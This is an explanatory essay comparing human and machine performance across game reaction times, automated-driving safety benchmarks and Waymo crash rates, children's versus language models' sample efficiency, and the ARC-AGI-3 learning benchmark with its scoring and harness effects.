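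That comparison understates the machine's advantage. The 250 milliseconds is a simple reaction time, whereas a fight in Dota offers many possible responses. By Hick's formula, a person choosing among seven equally likely responses needs about 600 milliseconds, while OpenAI Five's delay did not grow with the number of options. Professionals shorten their delay through practice and by anticipating what opponents will do, so their actual disadvantage is smaller than this estimate.

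### Strategy or hand speed?

For years, researchers wrote programs for the original StarCraft with no limit on actions per minute, and professionals still beat them. Speed alone was therefore not enough to win, and AlphaStar must have chosen its actions much better than those programs did.

AlphaStar's speed probably still decided some of the fights in January 2019, because the caps limited how many actions it took but not how accurately it aimed them. People take longer to hit a small or distant target, as Fitts's law describes, while AlphaStar sent its target's position straight to the game. That advantage makes it practical to control dozens of units separately, a tactic that a good strategist with human hands would sensibly avoid.

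The later results are consistent with this but don't prove it. A slower AlphaStar was still better than nearly all ranked players, but it no longer beat the best. It also faced a harder task, with more races, more maps and a wider range of opponents, so the drop can't be attributed to speed alone. OpenAI said that lengthening its system's reaction time to 200 milliseconds had no visible effect on its play because its strength lay in teamwork. This is evidence that strategy mattered, but it comes from the developer, which changed other match rules at the same time.

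A former semi-professional player, commenting on *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, called the whole debate misguided because being good at StarCraft largely means working out the right actions very quickly. This is a fair objection to handicapping a machine's thinking. It applies less well to clicking, since winning by placing clicks perfectly is little evidence of how well a system would plan anything else.

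### The "competent and careful" driver in UN rules

Regulators have written human reaction time into driving law. Regulation 157 of UNECE, the United Nations commission that sets vehicle rules for Europe and many other countries, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways without the driver steering. These systems must avoid any collision that a "competent and careful human driver" could have avoided. The regulation describes two simulated drivers that manufacturers and authorities can use to identify those collisions.

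One simulated driver has a fixed delay. If a car in the next lane strays more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane, the simulated driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The brakes then take 0.6 seconds to reach their full deceleration of 0.774 g. The simulated driver brakes only if a collision is less than 2 seconds away.

At 60 km/h, a car travels about 19 metres during that 1.15-second delay. Braking to a stop takes another 23 metres, for a total of 42. A machine that reacted instantly would save the 19 metres but not the 23, which depend on the brakes and the road. The delay is more than five times as long as a simple reaction in the laboratory, because the driver has to interpret another car's movement and shift a foot between pedals.

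The other simulated driver anticipates collisions by projecting both cars' paths. It has a reaction time of 0.75 seconds and brakes in proportion to the danger, gently at first (up to 4 m/s²) and harder if a crash is imminent (up to 6 m/s²). The regulation treats both drivers' performance as a minimum, and UNECE expects automated systems to avoid some collisions that people could not.

Neither simulated driver behaves much like a real one. *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) tested both on 38 near-crashes from recordings of volunteers driving on American roads. In each, another car had cut in sharply and the volunteer had braked in time. The researchers simulated each event, replacing the volunteer's braking with each simulated driver's response.

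The fixed-delay driver usually braked later than the volunteers, by a median of 0.5 seconds, and crashed in three of the 38 events. Without any braking, 24 of the events would have ended in a crash, so the fixed-delay driver failed in one eighth of the cases where braking was necessary. Its delay stays the same however fast the other car moves sideways, and all three crashes involved fast cut-ins. The anticipating driver never crashed, but it braked a median of 0.7 seconds earlier than the volunteers, and once braked for a car two lanes away.

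Two thirds of the volunteers were under 35, and Olleja and colleagues think they were probably average drivers or worse. But all of them had avoided a crash, and the sample left out events in which distraction played a part. Even so, a benchmark for competent driving is too low if it crashes where ordinary attentive people do not. The anticipating driver may be too high a standard, because a crash can be classed as preventable only because it braked at a small movement that a careful person would reasonably ignore.

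On June 24, 2026, UNECE adopted a broader framework covering all automated driving systems. It retains the competent and careful driver as a benchmark but sets no fixed performance figures (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026, *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*). Manufacturers must instead submit a safety case, a documented argument backed by simulations, track tests and road trials. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the proposed guidance would let manufacturers choose how to define the competent and careful driver if they explain their choice. This avoids writing another flawed model into regulation, but it will make different manufacturers' claims harder to compare.

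The binding version of the new rule, Regulation 185, will not take effect before the end of January 2027, because countries have six months to object to it under a United Nations (2026) notice dated July 30. UN News (2026) had reported in June that the new rule would probably take effect in about a month. A parallel text for countries such as the United States and Canada needs domestic legislation. As of December 2026, Regulation 157 is still the rule that includes reaction times.

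### Waymo's always-attentive driver

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has built its own reference driver, called NIEON ("non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict"). This simulated driver is sober, awake and already looking at the danger when it appears. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) notes that NIEON can steer as well as brake to avoid a collision, unlike the drivers in Regulation 157.

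NIEON's reaction time also varies with the situation. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) explains that Waymo fitted it to human drivers who had their eyes on the road when a conflict began. Response time rises linearly with the "ramp-up time", roughly how long the danger takes to become apparent. NIEON therefore responds faster to a car that suddenly swerves than to one that drifts, a difference the fixed-delay driver lacks.

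Waymo then simulates its own system and NIEON in the same conflicts and compares their collisions and injuries. Shifting the line up or down makes the reference driver slower or faster, much like choosing a different percentile of the human population. Waymo makes that choice, and the result of the comparison depends on it. The test also starts from a conflict that somebody else has caused, so it doesn't measure how well the system stays out of conflicts in the first place.

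### The crash rates of real drivers

Nobody watches the road constantly. People drive drunk, look at their phones and lose concentration after too little sleep. When a machine's crash rate is compared with that of human drivers, the human rate reflects all of these failures.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is the most thorough recent comparison by outside researchers. The study, for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group funded by insurers, compares driverless Waymo cars with all drivers in the same urban areas from 2021 to 2024. It excludes motorways because Waymo did not yet use them.

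The main difficulty was deciding what counts as a crash. Federal rules required companies to report even trivial contact, whereas people often don't report real crashes to the police. According to Waymo's safety page, 43% of reported collisions changed the car's speed by less than 1 mph. Teoh and colleagues read the descriptions of 736 incidents involving several companies and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They answered yes or maybe for 159, and 64 of those involved driverless Waymo cars.

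| | Waymo | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven | 50 million | 222 billion |
| Crashes per million miles | 1.28 | 4.06 |
| Injury crashes per million miles | 0.28 | 1.49 |

Waymo's overall rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%, and its injury rate was 81% lower. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and only 35% lower in San Francisco. Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain the smaller difference in San Francisco. In Austin the rate was 3% higher, but that figure is based on very few miles.

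Some of the injury difference is unrelated to driving, because nearly half of the Waymo cars that crashed were empty and had nobody inside to hurt. About half of Waymo's crashes were also on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, and the researchers lacked the mileage figures to adjust for this. Waymo had no fatal crashes, but human drivers are involved in about one per 45 million miles, so only about one would be expected in 50 million miles.

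Waymo's latest figures cover more miles. Loupia's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026) says the company reported in September that its cars had been in 841 fewer injury crashes over 271 million driverless miles than human drivers would have been. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) gives the reduction as a percentage. Together these figures imply about 185 injury crashes, where Waymo expected human drivers to have about 1,025, or 3.8 per million miles. That human benchmark is more than twice the rate in the insurance institute's study, probably in part because Waymo's researchers add an estimate of unreported crashes. Even so, the percentage reductions from the two sources are close. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) reports that Waymo claims a larger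 reduction for serious crashes.

These results are good evidence that a mile in a Waymo, on the streets where it operates, leads to fewer crashes than an average mile of human driving, but they don't show that Waymo drives better than a careful person. Suppose that drunk, distracted and reckless driving causes half of all human crashes but accounts for few of the miles. Everyone else would then crash about 2 times per million miles, and Waymo's advantage over them would shrink from 68% to 37%. If such driving caused 68% of crashes, the advantage would disappear.

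Crash rates don't show that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers because they react faster. In Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026), Teoh points out that the cars don't get distracted or drunk and, as far as the researchers know, don't speed. In 28 of the 64 crashes, the Waymo was standing still.

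## How much experience people need to learn a language

Children learn to speak from remarkably little speech. Michael Frank, a cognitive scientist at Stanford University, told MIT Technology Review in August 2026 that toddlers begin to produce sentences after hearing about 10 to 30 million words. *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes him as saying that GPT-2, a language model from 2019, becomes "a nonsense generator" when trained on 30 million words.

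Frank is comparing sample efficiency, which is how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. It is separate from the time, computation and energy that learning takes. A child takes years to learn a language, while a model can process trillions of words in a few months because thousands of chips run in parallel. A brain runs on about 20 watts, which adds up to roughly 900 kilowatt-hours by the age of five, but training a large model takes millions of kilowatt-hours. Frank also said that to match a toddler, developers still have to "burn down a forest" and gather up all of human knowledge, though only the second part concerns sample efficiency, since the first is about energy.

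The words a model trains on can be counted in two ways. If a model trains on a thousand-word article ten times, *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) counts one thousand words of text but ten thousand words of exposure.

### Counting the words children hear

Researchers usually have a child wear a small recorder, often for a whole day. Software or a transcriber counts the words spoken nearby, and the researchers extrapolate to months and years. The estimate depends on whether they include television and conversations between adults, which a child may ignore.

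Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, puts a soft upper bound at about a million words a month. Children who grow up around little speech hear about 100,000. These rates give the following totals:

| Age | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 million | 60 million |
| 20, speech only | 30 million | 200 million |
| 20, including a lot of reading | – | 400 million |

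Other estimates fall within this range. *Increasing The Performance of Cognitively Inspired Data-Efficient Language Models via Implicit Structure* (2023) cites 2 to 7 million words a year, or 10 to 35 million by the age of five. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) uses about 50 million words by age five, the age at which several studies find that children process syntax much as adults do.

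Frank's estimate of 10 to 30 million words for toddlers seems to describe fairly talkative homes. By age two and a half, a child has heard 30 million words at Frank's upper rate but only 3 million at his lower one. Children in quieter homes also learn to talk, so the minimum a child needs is probably well below 10 million words. Nobody knows that minimum, because researchers can't ethically reduce a child's input to find it.

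### How much more text models need

Large language models often train on 1 trillion to 10 trillion words (Feng, Tan and Frank, 2026, *Baby Scale*), though many companies keep their figures secret. Ten trillion words is between 330,000 and a million times Frank's estimate for a toddler, and 25,000 times the total for a 20-year-old who reads a lot. A child hearing a million words a month would need more than 800,000 years to hear ten trillion.

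Published ratios are often smaller. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) puts the difference at three or four orders of magnitude (factors of ten), because it counts up to 100 million words for the child. Frank's 2023 paper gives a difference of up to five orders of magnitude, using models trained on about a trillion words or fewer. A ratio therefore means little without the person's age and the size of the model's training set.

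In *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, Kodner, Payne and Heinz call children's ability to learn from so little speech "the central mystery of language learning". But the ratio of a model's training words to the words a child hears is, on its own, weak evidence about learning ability, because a model trained on 10 trillion words has learned many things that a toddler has not. A better test is to train a model on about as many words as a child hears and see what it learns.

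### The BabyLM challenge

Academic researchers have run the BabyLM challenge every year since 2023. Under the current rules (BabyLM, 2026), entrants train a model on at most 10 million words in one track or 100 million in another, and the model may go through the text no more than ten times. A new track covers English, Dutch and Chinese.

The organisers introduced the limit on repetition in 2025. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, explain that extra passes had improved scores the year before, which favoured teams with more computers, and that no child hears the same words dozens of times. Ten passes over 100 million words still amount to a billion words of exposure. The organisers had earlier defended repetition by arguing that people can return to their memories of what they heard, but Bazin and colleagues object that the organisers gave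 no evidence for this.

Only part of the training text is what a child would hear. Of the standard 100 million words, 29 million come from transcripts of conversations with children. The rest is mostly children's books, film subtitles and a simplified version of Wikipedia. Entrants may use their own text instead of the standard set.

The main grammar test, BLiMP, consists of 67,000 pairs of sentences such as "The keys are on the table" and "The keys is on the table". A model gets a pair right if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. Other tests measure everyday knowledge, the ability to track objects as they move between boxes, and whether models learn words in roughly the same order as children.

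| BLiMP result | Words of training text | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Best entry that Bazin and colleagues found | 10 million | 81% |
| Best entry that Bazin and colleagues found | 100 million | 86% |
| Leading entries, September 2026 | 10 million | 67–73% |
| Best entry, May 2026 | 100 million | 81% |
| Individual adults | – | about 90% |
| Adults' pooled answers | – | 96% |

The September results come from Yang and colleagues, and *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports the one from May. The drop since the best entries in 2024 doesn't mean the field has gone backwards, because entrants that year could repeat their text as often as they liked, and the September entries are the leaders on an average of nine measures, not on grammar alone. Progress has still been slow. In the 100-million-word track in 2025, the best new model averaged 39.0 across the tests, while a retrained version of the previous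 year's winner scored 43.5.

A model from Zhejiang University, developed by an AI research system called Qiushi Engine, led the 10-million-word leaderboard on September 8, 2026. Its average score was 42.25, which is not a percentage of English understood. Yang and colleagues show that the leading models' abilities are very uneven. The models scored 36% to 41% on questions about everyday physical actions, where guessing would give 37.5%. They scored 17% to 29% on tracking objects. The 2025 version of that test offered five answers, so guessing would give 20%.

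### How close the models come to people

The best models trained on about as many words as a child encounters score within a few points of an individual adult on ordinary grammar, but they do worse on the rarer constructions that linguists consider hardest to learn from examples. To turn "The dog that is barking is hungry" into a question, a speaker has to move the second "is" to the front, because it belongs to the main clause. A learner who moved the first one would say "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" Bazin and colleagues report that models trained on up to 50 million words barely beat chance at forming questions, and that increasing the training text from 10 million to 50 million words made no difference.

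However, Rozner, Weissweiler and Shain (2025) found that models from the 2024 challenge had learned many different constructions, including hard ones. The scores also need careful interpretation, because Papusoi and Nisioi (2025) found that a flaw in the scoring software let a model get full marks by giving both sentences in every pair the same probability.

Charpentier and colleagues found that some models trained on 100 million words did about as well on BLiMP as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, which was trained on vastly more text. Most of the grammar that BLiMP tests can evidently be learned from about as much language as a person hears while growing up. The additional text mainly improves other abilities, such as reading comprehension and factual recall.

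The argument that people are the better learners therefore doesn't depend on the million-to-one ratio. Children become fluent after tens of millions of words and models given the same number do not, so children must get more out of each word. But this follows only if the child starts with no more than the model, receives nothing but words, and has the same things to learn.

### Evolution as earlier training

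Hundreds of millions of years of natural selection shaped a newborn's brain, whereas a BabyLM model starts with random weights. Frank lists this difference among the likely explanations for the gap. Some psychologists think that infants are born with a basic understanding of objects, people and events, which would give them a considerable head start. In MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences' *What children can teach us about building better AI*, the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum says that humans are "intelligent from the start". On this view, evolution did the equivalent of a model's early training, so counting only the words a child hears leaves out most of the training.

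The size of the genome limits how much children can inherit from evolution. The genome has about 3 billion letters of 2 bits each, or 6 billion bits. At Shannon's rough figure of one bit per character, a model's training text of 10 trillion words contains about 50 trillion bits, over 8,000 times as much. Evolution can't have given children anything like the contents of that text. It also didn't teach them any particular language, since a baby can grow up speaking whichever one it hears.

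But the genome's 6 billion bits are still 40 times the information in the 30 million words a toddler has heard. Only a fraction of the genome affects the brain, but a small amount of the right information could greatly reduce the data a learner needs. For example, a built-in expectation that sentences consist of phrases within phrases would rule out the mistake with "is" almost immediately. The linguist Noam Chomsky has long argued that children are born with such language-specific constraints. Some researchers think he is wrong because language models learn grammar without them. Bazin and colleagues reply that the BabyLM models don't support this conclusion, because they do worse than people when trained on only as many words as a child encounters. The models' failure doesn't prove Chomsky right either, since a better general-purpose learner might succeed.

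Models also benefit from work done before training. Engineers spent decades testing network designs and training methods, none of which counts as experience in BabyLM. Evolution seems more like the engineers' search for a good learner than like reading text, although it probably went further than they did.

If evolution accounts for the gap, children's advantage over machines may be a better starting point rather than a better way of learning. Even so, a new model with random weights will need far more words to learn to hold a conversation than the few tens of millions a child born today will need.

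### Sight, sound and company

Children see, touch and hear the things that people are talking about, and measured as raw data, a child receives more than the model does. Estimates for the optic nerve range from about 10 million to 100 million bits per second, so in five years of 12-hour days a single eye sends the brain between 0.8 and 8 quadrillion bits. The model's ten trillion words, stored at 8 bits per character, take up 0.4 quadrillion bits.

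The amount of raw data is a poor measure of experience, though, because most of what the eye sends is nearly the same from one moment to the next. Sight also helps with some parts of language more than others. Seeing a dog helps a child learn what "dog" means but not where to put "is" in a question. Children born blind become fluent speakers, so sight can't be essential to learning grammar.

In one study, a simple neural network learned to connect some words with the objects they name. Researchers trained it on video from a camera that a baby wore on his head, together with transcripts of what people said. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Learns Words From a Human Baby’s Perspective, Using Headcam Footage* reports that the recordings contained about 250,000 words and that the network had no built-in knowledge of language.

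Pictures have not yet helped models in BabyLM. None of the 2024 entries that used them beat the organisers' own models, and the only such entry in 2025 averaged 19.9, compared with 31.1 for the better of the organisers' two models. This may only mean that researchers haven't worked out how to use pictures, and Charpentier and colleagues acknowledge that the format in which they supplied the images may have held entrants back.

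Children also learn from people who respond to them. Caroline Rowland, a psychologist quoted in the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Brains over Bots*, emphasises that children seek out experiences and adjust to what happens. BabyLM tried a version of this in 2025 by having a larger model comment on or score what a smaller one wrote, but the results were no better than training on ordinary text. Interaction may help children mainly by getting them to pay attention, which isn't a problem for a model because its training uses every word.

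Models trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children did no better on the BLiMP grammar test than models trained on the same amount of Wikipedia. This suggests that the way adults talk to children doesn't explain children's advantage over models in learning language. Feng and colleagues trained models on recordings from 20 English-speaking families, about 2.8 million tokens in total. The best models averaged 67% on a grammar test with simple vocabulary and scored close to 50%, or chance, on everyday knowledge. The recordings contain only a small part of what those children heard, so these scores can't be compared directly with the children's own progress.

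The senses could explain much of a child's lead in knowing what words mean and how the world works, which is where small models do worst. They explain the difference in grammar less convincingly.

### Whether models and children learn the same thing

A large model learns dozens or hundreds of languages, several programming languages and a good part of medicine, law and chemistry, while a toddler learns one or two languages and how things work at home. Even the most efficient learner cannot know a court's ruling without reading or hearing about it, so the model needs some of the 10 trillion words to cover so many subjects.

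The number of languages a model learns explains little of the gap. Even if its text were divided equally among 300 languages, each would get 33 billion words, over a thousand times what a toddler hears. *Bringing Up a Bilingual BabyLM* found that models trained on 100 million words in two languages did about as well in one of them as models that had seen only that language, and also did well in the other. Adding a second language seems to have little effect on performance in the first, at least on that scale.

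Factual knowledge probably explains more, though nobody has worked out how much. BabyLM avoids the question by holding the amount of text constant, and people still do better. Its results are therefore better evidence of a human advantage than the million-to-one ratio, though the advantage they show is much smaller.

### Learning from a few examples

Large models can learn a new task from instructions or a few examples in the prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. Some people consider this the fairer comparison, because an adult learning a new subject also draws on years of earlier learning. In 2024 Google gave its Gemini 1.5 model a grammar book, a word list and about 400 example sentences of Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers. The model translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same materials.

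Frank replies that children can do this too, with far less preparation. Even a child who has heard little language can learn the rules of a new board game at school. The BabyLM organisers wanted to test their models with prompts in 2025 but dropped the plan because in-context learning did not develop reliably from so little text. Charpentier and colleagues cite earlier work that found the mechanism needed for in-context learning only after training on 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, at least six times what a well-read 20-year-old has heard and read. A model also loses what it learned from a prompt when the context window is cleared, unless the surrounding software saves it, whereas a person may remember what they learned for years.

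The right comparison depends on the purpose. An employer who wants to know how quickly an existing model can learn the firm's procedures should compare it with an experienced adult and ignore how much training the model needed. Someone studying how brains and networks learn has to include that training.

### What the gap means for machines

Sample efficiency determines how much text a system needs to reach a given level of skill, but it doesn't limit the level the system can reach. With enough data, a system that learns inefficiently can still surpass people. Tenenbaum points out that AI systems already outdo human biologists at protein folding without knowing what a protein is.

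Needing a lot of training text is also less of a drawback for a machine, because developers can copy a trained model as often as they like. If a billion people use a model trained on 10 trillion words, its training amounts to 10,000 words per user, whereas each child has to hear millions of words to learn a language.

Models' inefficient learning matters most where data is scarce, as with languages that few people write, rare diseases and new techniques. It could also slow the development of the largest models, and Frank warned in 2023 that developers might run out of good text.

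Children learn a language from tens of millions of words, so a physical system can do it without the trillions that models use. Engineers might one day match children's efficiency without copying the brain. But a model that learned as efficiently as a child and read 10 trillion words would not necessarily be a million times more capable than a toddler. In BabyLM, ten times as much text raised the best grammar score by only five points.

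## How quickly people and AI systems learn an unfamiliar task

Psychologists follow learning from start to finish by giving people small, unfamiliar tasks and recording every attempt. They use small tasks because a childhood of language learning is too long to observe in a laboratory. AI researchers do something similar with video games, where they can count the moves or hours of play each learner needs.

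### Practice curves

A practice curve usually plots the time a person takes on each successive trial. Most curves fall steeply at first and then flatten, though the flattening can take a very long time. In 1959 the psychologist Edward Crossman found that operators of cigar-making machines were still getting faster after more than a million cigars.

In 1981 Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom of Carnegie Mellon University collected practice curves from tasks as different as mirror tracing and geometry proofs. They concluded that a single formula, the power law of practice, describes them all:

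T = A + B N^(−α)

*T* is the time taken on trial *N*, *A* is the time that would remain after unlimited practice, *B* is the time that practice can remove, and α sets how quickly practice removes it. If *A* is 1 second, *B* is 9 seconds and α is 0.5, quadrupling the number of trials halves the time that practice can still remove. The first trial takes 10 seconds, the fourth 5.5, the 16th 3.25 and the 64th about 2.1.

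Andrew Heathcote, Scott Brown and Douglas Mewhort challenged this in 2000. They reanalysed 7,910 practice series from 475 people and found that an exponential curve fitted better in every data set that nobody had averaged:

T = A + B e^(−αN)

Under this formula, each trial removes the same fraction of what is left to gain, whereas under the power law that fraction keeps shrinking. Averaging can make exponential learners look like power-law learners. Suppose two people start with the same amount left to gain, and one halves it every 2 trials while the other halves it every 20. Their average drops by 28% in the first two trials, mostly because of the fast learner. Once the fast learner has almost nothing left to gain, the average drops by only about 7% every two trials. The average therefore falls by a shrinking fraction, as it would under a power law, even though each person's fraction stays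 constant.

Any estimate of a human limit depends on the formula used. A power law keeps falling long after an exponential has levelled off, so fitting both to the same data gives different values of *A*, the fastest time people could ever reach.

Comparing learners by how many trials they need to reach a given time can also give a very different impression from comparing their times after the same number of trials. In the example above, a person takes 2.6 seconds after 32 trials and 2.1 seconds after 64. A learner who reaches 2.1 seconds in 32 trials needs half as many trials to get there, but is only half a second faster than that person after 32 trials.

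### Atari games

In 2015 DeepMind published DQN, a neural network that learned to play 49 Atari games from the screen image and the score. It played each game for about 38 days of continuous play, about 460 times as long as a professional games tester, who practised each for about two hours. DQN scored at least three quarters as much as the tester on 29 of the games. Other people learned within minutes to play some of these games well.

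People started with knowledge that DQN lacked, such as what a ladder or a key is for. In 2018, Rachit Dubey and colleagues redrew a simple game so that its objects no longer looked familiar, and people took several times as long to finish it.

Later systems closed the gap in playing time. In 2021, EfficientZero learned 26 Atari games from about two hours of play each, with a median score 109% of the tester's. It did so by reusing its limited experience and planning ahead with a learned model of each game, both of which take a lot of computation.

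### The ARC-AGI-3 games

The ARC Prize Foundation builds tests meant to show how far AI is from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person. In March 2026 it released ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small games that come without stated rules or goals. Players see a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell.

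The games avoid words, numbers and familiar pictures. According to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), they rely only on basic ideas about objects, shapes, physics and things that act with intent. Nothing moves until the player acts, so reaction time doesn't matter. Each game has several levels. The first is an easy one that serves as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The designers checked that random play would almost never complete a level.

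Only 25 of the games are public. The other 110 are harder and have mostly different rules, so a developer can't prepare a model by training it on the public ones alone.

### The human study

ARC Prize tested members of the public in 90-minute sessions at a centre in San Francisco. Participants got no instructions for individual games and had one attempt at each. They could restart a level but not replay a completed one. Staff prompted them to finish after 20 minutes on a game, and the attempt ended at 30 minutes. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, which accompanied the first release of the data, reports 458 participants and a base payment of about $130, whereas the paper reports 486 participants and a fee of $115 to $140. Both report a bonus of $5 for each game solved.

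The paper records 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games, with a median length of 7.4 minutes. ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two people had completed every level, and sent the others back for revision. Its claim that humans can solve 100% of the games follows from this rule and doesn't mean that a typical person can solve them all. On the 25 public games, which are easier, the published counts add up to 145 complete solutions in 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried one game solved it, while only 2 of 14 solved another.

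### How the scoring works

A program can finish a game without learning much about it if it tries enough actions. In a trial competition described in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025), the winning entry used 255,964 actions and completed 18 levels, or about 14,000 per completed level. ARC Prize therefore scores action efficiency, meaning how few actions a player needs compared with people. It adapted this approach from a study of game learning by Joshua Tenenbaum's laboratory at MIT.

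The score for each completed level is:

S = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

Here *h* is the human baseline for the level, in actions, and *a* is the number of actions the AI system took. If the baseline is 10 actions, a system that takes 10 scores 100%, one that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. The cap of 115% prevents a lucky shortcut on one level from making up for poor play elsewhere. The formula printed in the paper applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 132%, but the paper's text and ARC Prize's scoring documentation both give 115% as the maximum.

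Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the fifth has five times the weight of the first, so a system that completes only the first four can score at most 10/15, or 66.7%. The total score is the average over all games and can't exceed 100%. To save money, ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the human median on a level. Completing the level at that point would earn only 4%.

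### Which people set the baseline

ARC Prize originally used the second-best player on each level as the baseline. When it released the human data, it switched to the median player and raised the cap from 100% to 115%. It had found that an unlucky early choice in one game could make the second-best player's count impossible to match. On the game that all ten participants solved, the new rule moves the baseline from second place to sixth, because ARC Prize takes the slower of the two middle players when the number of players is even.

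ARC Prize says the two changes together raised scores by about half a percentage point. But AI systems scored close to zero at the time, and the effect on a system near human level could be much larger. If the second-best player needed 20 actions and the median player needed 30, the score of a system that took 30 would rise from 44% to 100%.

The median also covers only the people who completed the level. Twelve people tried the public game sp80 and two finished it, so the baseline for its last level is the slower of those two, who was second-best of the twelve. On hard levels, the "median human" is therefore better than a typical player. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published game records that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. A system that scores 100% has matched the people who succeeded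 and scored well above the average tester.

### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

When ARC-AGI-3 came out, the best leading model scored 0.5%. The scores below are for the semi-private set, 55 games that ARC Prize uses to test commercial models. A harness is the software that gives a model inputs, memory and tools during a test.

| Date (2026) | Model | Standard harness | Provider's own harness |
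|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | – |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the September results. ARC Prize compared people with a run that used OpenAI's harness and the model's maximum reasoning effort. In that run, GPT-6 Astra scored 98.6%. It took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The 99.9% score came from a run with slightly lower reasoning effort.

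TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3. It needed the provider's harness to do so, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). The November scores on the standard harness appeared in Zvi Mowshowitz's AI newsletter.

In these results, ARC Prize found that once a leading model has learned how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do. This contradicted ARC Prize's own prediction that AI systems would need many more actions than people even on games they could solve.

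### Why the harness made such a difference

In July, after GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8%, OpenAI investigated the standard harness and found that it discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and brief notes but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the model could no longer see its oldest moves either.

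OpenAI then kept the reasoning and had the model summarise the record when it grew too long. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text. The provider's harness for GPT-6 Astra does the same two things. With it, Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than at maximum effort on the standard harness. Remembering its earlier work evidently helped Astra more than thinking longer about each move.

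TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises news coverage, including its own, for comparing GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because the two models used different harnesses. On the standard harness, which is the right basis for comparing the models, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, still a very large gain.

The provider's harness seems fairer for comparing models with people. The participants in San Francisco remembered what they had been thinking a move earlier, and a test that erased their thoughts after every key press would have measured something different. The standard score is also hard to interpret in human terms, because a model could get about 63% either by completing every level with 26% more actions than the baseline or by playing the early levels perfectly and failing many of the last ones.

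ARC Prize has good reason to be wary of harnesses that contain advice about the games. In early tests, one such harness, built at Duke University, raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. OpenAI's settings contain no such advice, and any developer can use them. ARC Prize now publishes both scores.

ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness that let it write and run code, which it used to build maze solvers, planners and programs that checked its predictions against the game. The human participants had no such tools, not even a scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats Astra's results with the harness as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

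### Reasoning that the score doesn't count

Only moves that affect the game count as actions. A model can consider a thousand possible sequences before pressing a key and get the same score as if it had pressed the key at once. People could also think without penalty, but they had at most 30 minutes per game.

Action efficiency therefore measures how much experience of the game a player needs, and Astra's 51.7% saving in actions doesn't mean that it learned in half the time or with half the effort. The saving also may not come entirely from learning. Players use some actions to discover the rules and the rest to carry out a plan, and ARC Prize's comparison with the baseline counts both together. A model that needs as many actions as a person to discover the rules can still save actions by working out a shorter route.

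Earlier training is another uncounted resource. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper argues that models had probably been trained on many puzzles resembling those in the previous two ARC tests, whether or not their developers intended it. Outsiders can't inspect Astra's training data to see whether it included games like these. The human participants had also learned other games before.

### Cost and energy

The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize says it paid participants $115 for a session of about nine games, or $12.78 per game, plus $5 for each game solved. The run therefore cost roughly 20 times as much per game as a person.

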